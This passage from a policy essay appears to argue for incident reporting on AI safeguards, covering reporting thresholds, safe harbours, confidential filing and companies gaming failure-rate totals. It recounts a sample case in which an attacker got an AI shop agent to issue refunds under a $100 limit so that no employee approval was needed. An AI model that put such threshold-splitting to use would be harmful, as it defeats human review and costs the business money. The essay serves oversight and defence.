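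The refund limit counts as "held" because it was meant to cap the loss per hour, not to prevent false refunds. The record therefore has to state what each safeguard was meant to do, or two people may classify the same limit differently. It also has to give the $100 threshold for approvals, or a reader would not learn that the attacker could avoid an employee's check by asking for a smaller refund.

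### Would this be too much work?

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Reporting requirements for nuclear power reactors and independent spent fuel storage installations* (2000) changed the nuclear industry's reporting rules to reduce unnecessary reports about events of little or no safety significance. In 2018, the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, asked the NRC to stop requiring immediate notification of non-emergency events. The NRC agreed to consider the request in *Elimination of Immediate Notification Requirements for Nonemergency Events* (2021), but the four-hour and eight-hour deadlines were still in the regulations in July 2026.

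An AI company could not write a report every time a safeguard has to act, because a popular chatbot's filter may block thousands of messages a day. A reporting threshold would mostly solve this. The company could submit a full record when harm exceeds a set level, or when it uses a rare, drastic fail-safe, such as shutting down a service or rolling back a model. For routine blocks, it could send a monthly total compiled automatically from its logs.

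Gailmard and colleagues want to start with a narrow list of events because broad criteria can overwhelm an agency with unimportant reports. A narrow list is sensible for full records, but if it contains only harmful events, it leaves out the safeguards that prevented harm. The monthly totals are therefore necessary from the beginning.

### Liability and secrecy

Companies also fear that an honest record will be used against them in court. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that uncertainty about liability can discourage them from documenting incidents at all. Gailmard and colleagues suggest a safe harbour, which would spare a company punitive enforcement if it reports promptly and openly and was not wilfully negligent.

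A safe harbour would probably produce more reports, but it would give companies an incentive to say that an attacker circumvented a filter that was in fact off, since a disabled filter looks more like negligence. The tamper-evident change logs that Sidhu and colleagues recommend are the best check on this. A safe harbour can also preserve a victim's right to sue. California's compulsory data breach reporting system, one of 11 that Gailmard and colleagues compare, gives companies no liability protection, so protection seems to matter most where reporting is voluntary.

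If the sample record leaked, the next attacker would learn that refunds under $100 need no approval. The shop could avoid most of this risk by sending the full record confidentially to an authority, which would publish only totals across many companies, and only after the shop had repaired the weakness. But the tests of MELON showed that secrecy alone is a weak defence.

Confidential filing makes the authority's files an attractive target for thieves and prevents outside researchers from checking the authority's conclusions. Even if the authority publishes only totals, readers may be able to guess which company had the failures when only a handful of companies make the most capable models.

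Companies could also manipulate the totals. If the shop counted 36,000 crude spam messages as blocked attacks, its failure rate would fall from 0.3% to 0.03% even though the filter had not improved. A company that searched hard for missed attacks would also report more failures than one that never looked. An authority that wants to compare companies therefore has to define what counts as an attack and check samples of the logs itself. It should also require each company to report how it searched for missed attacks.
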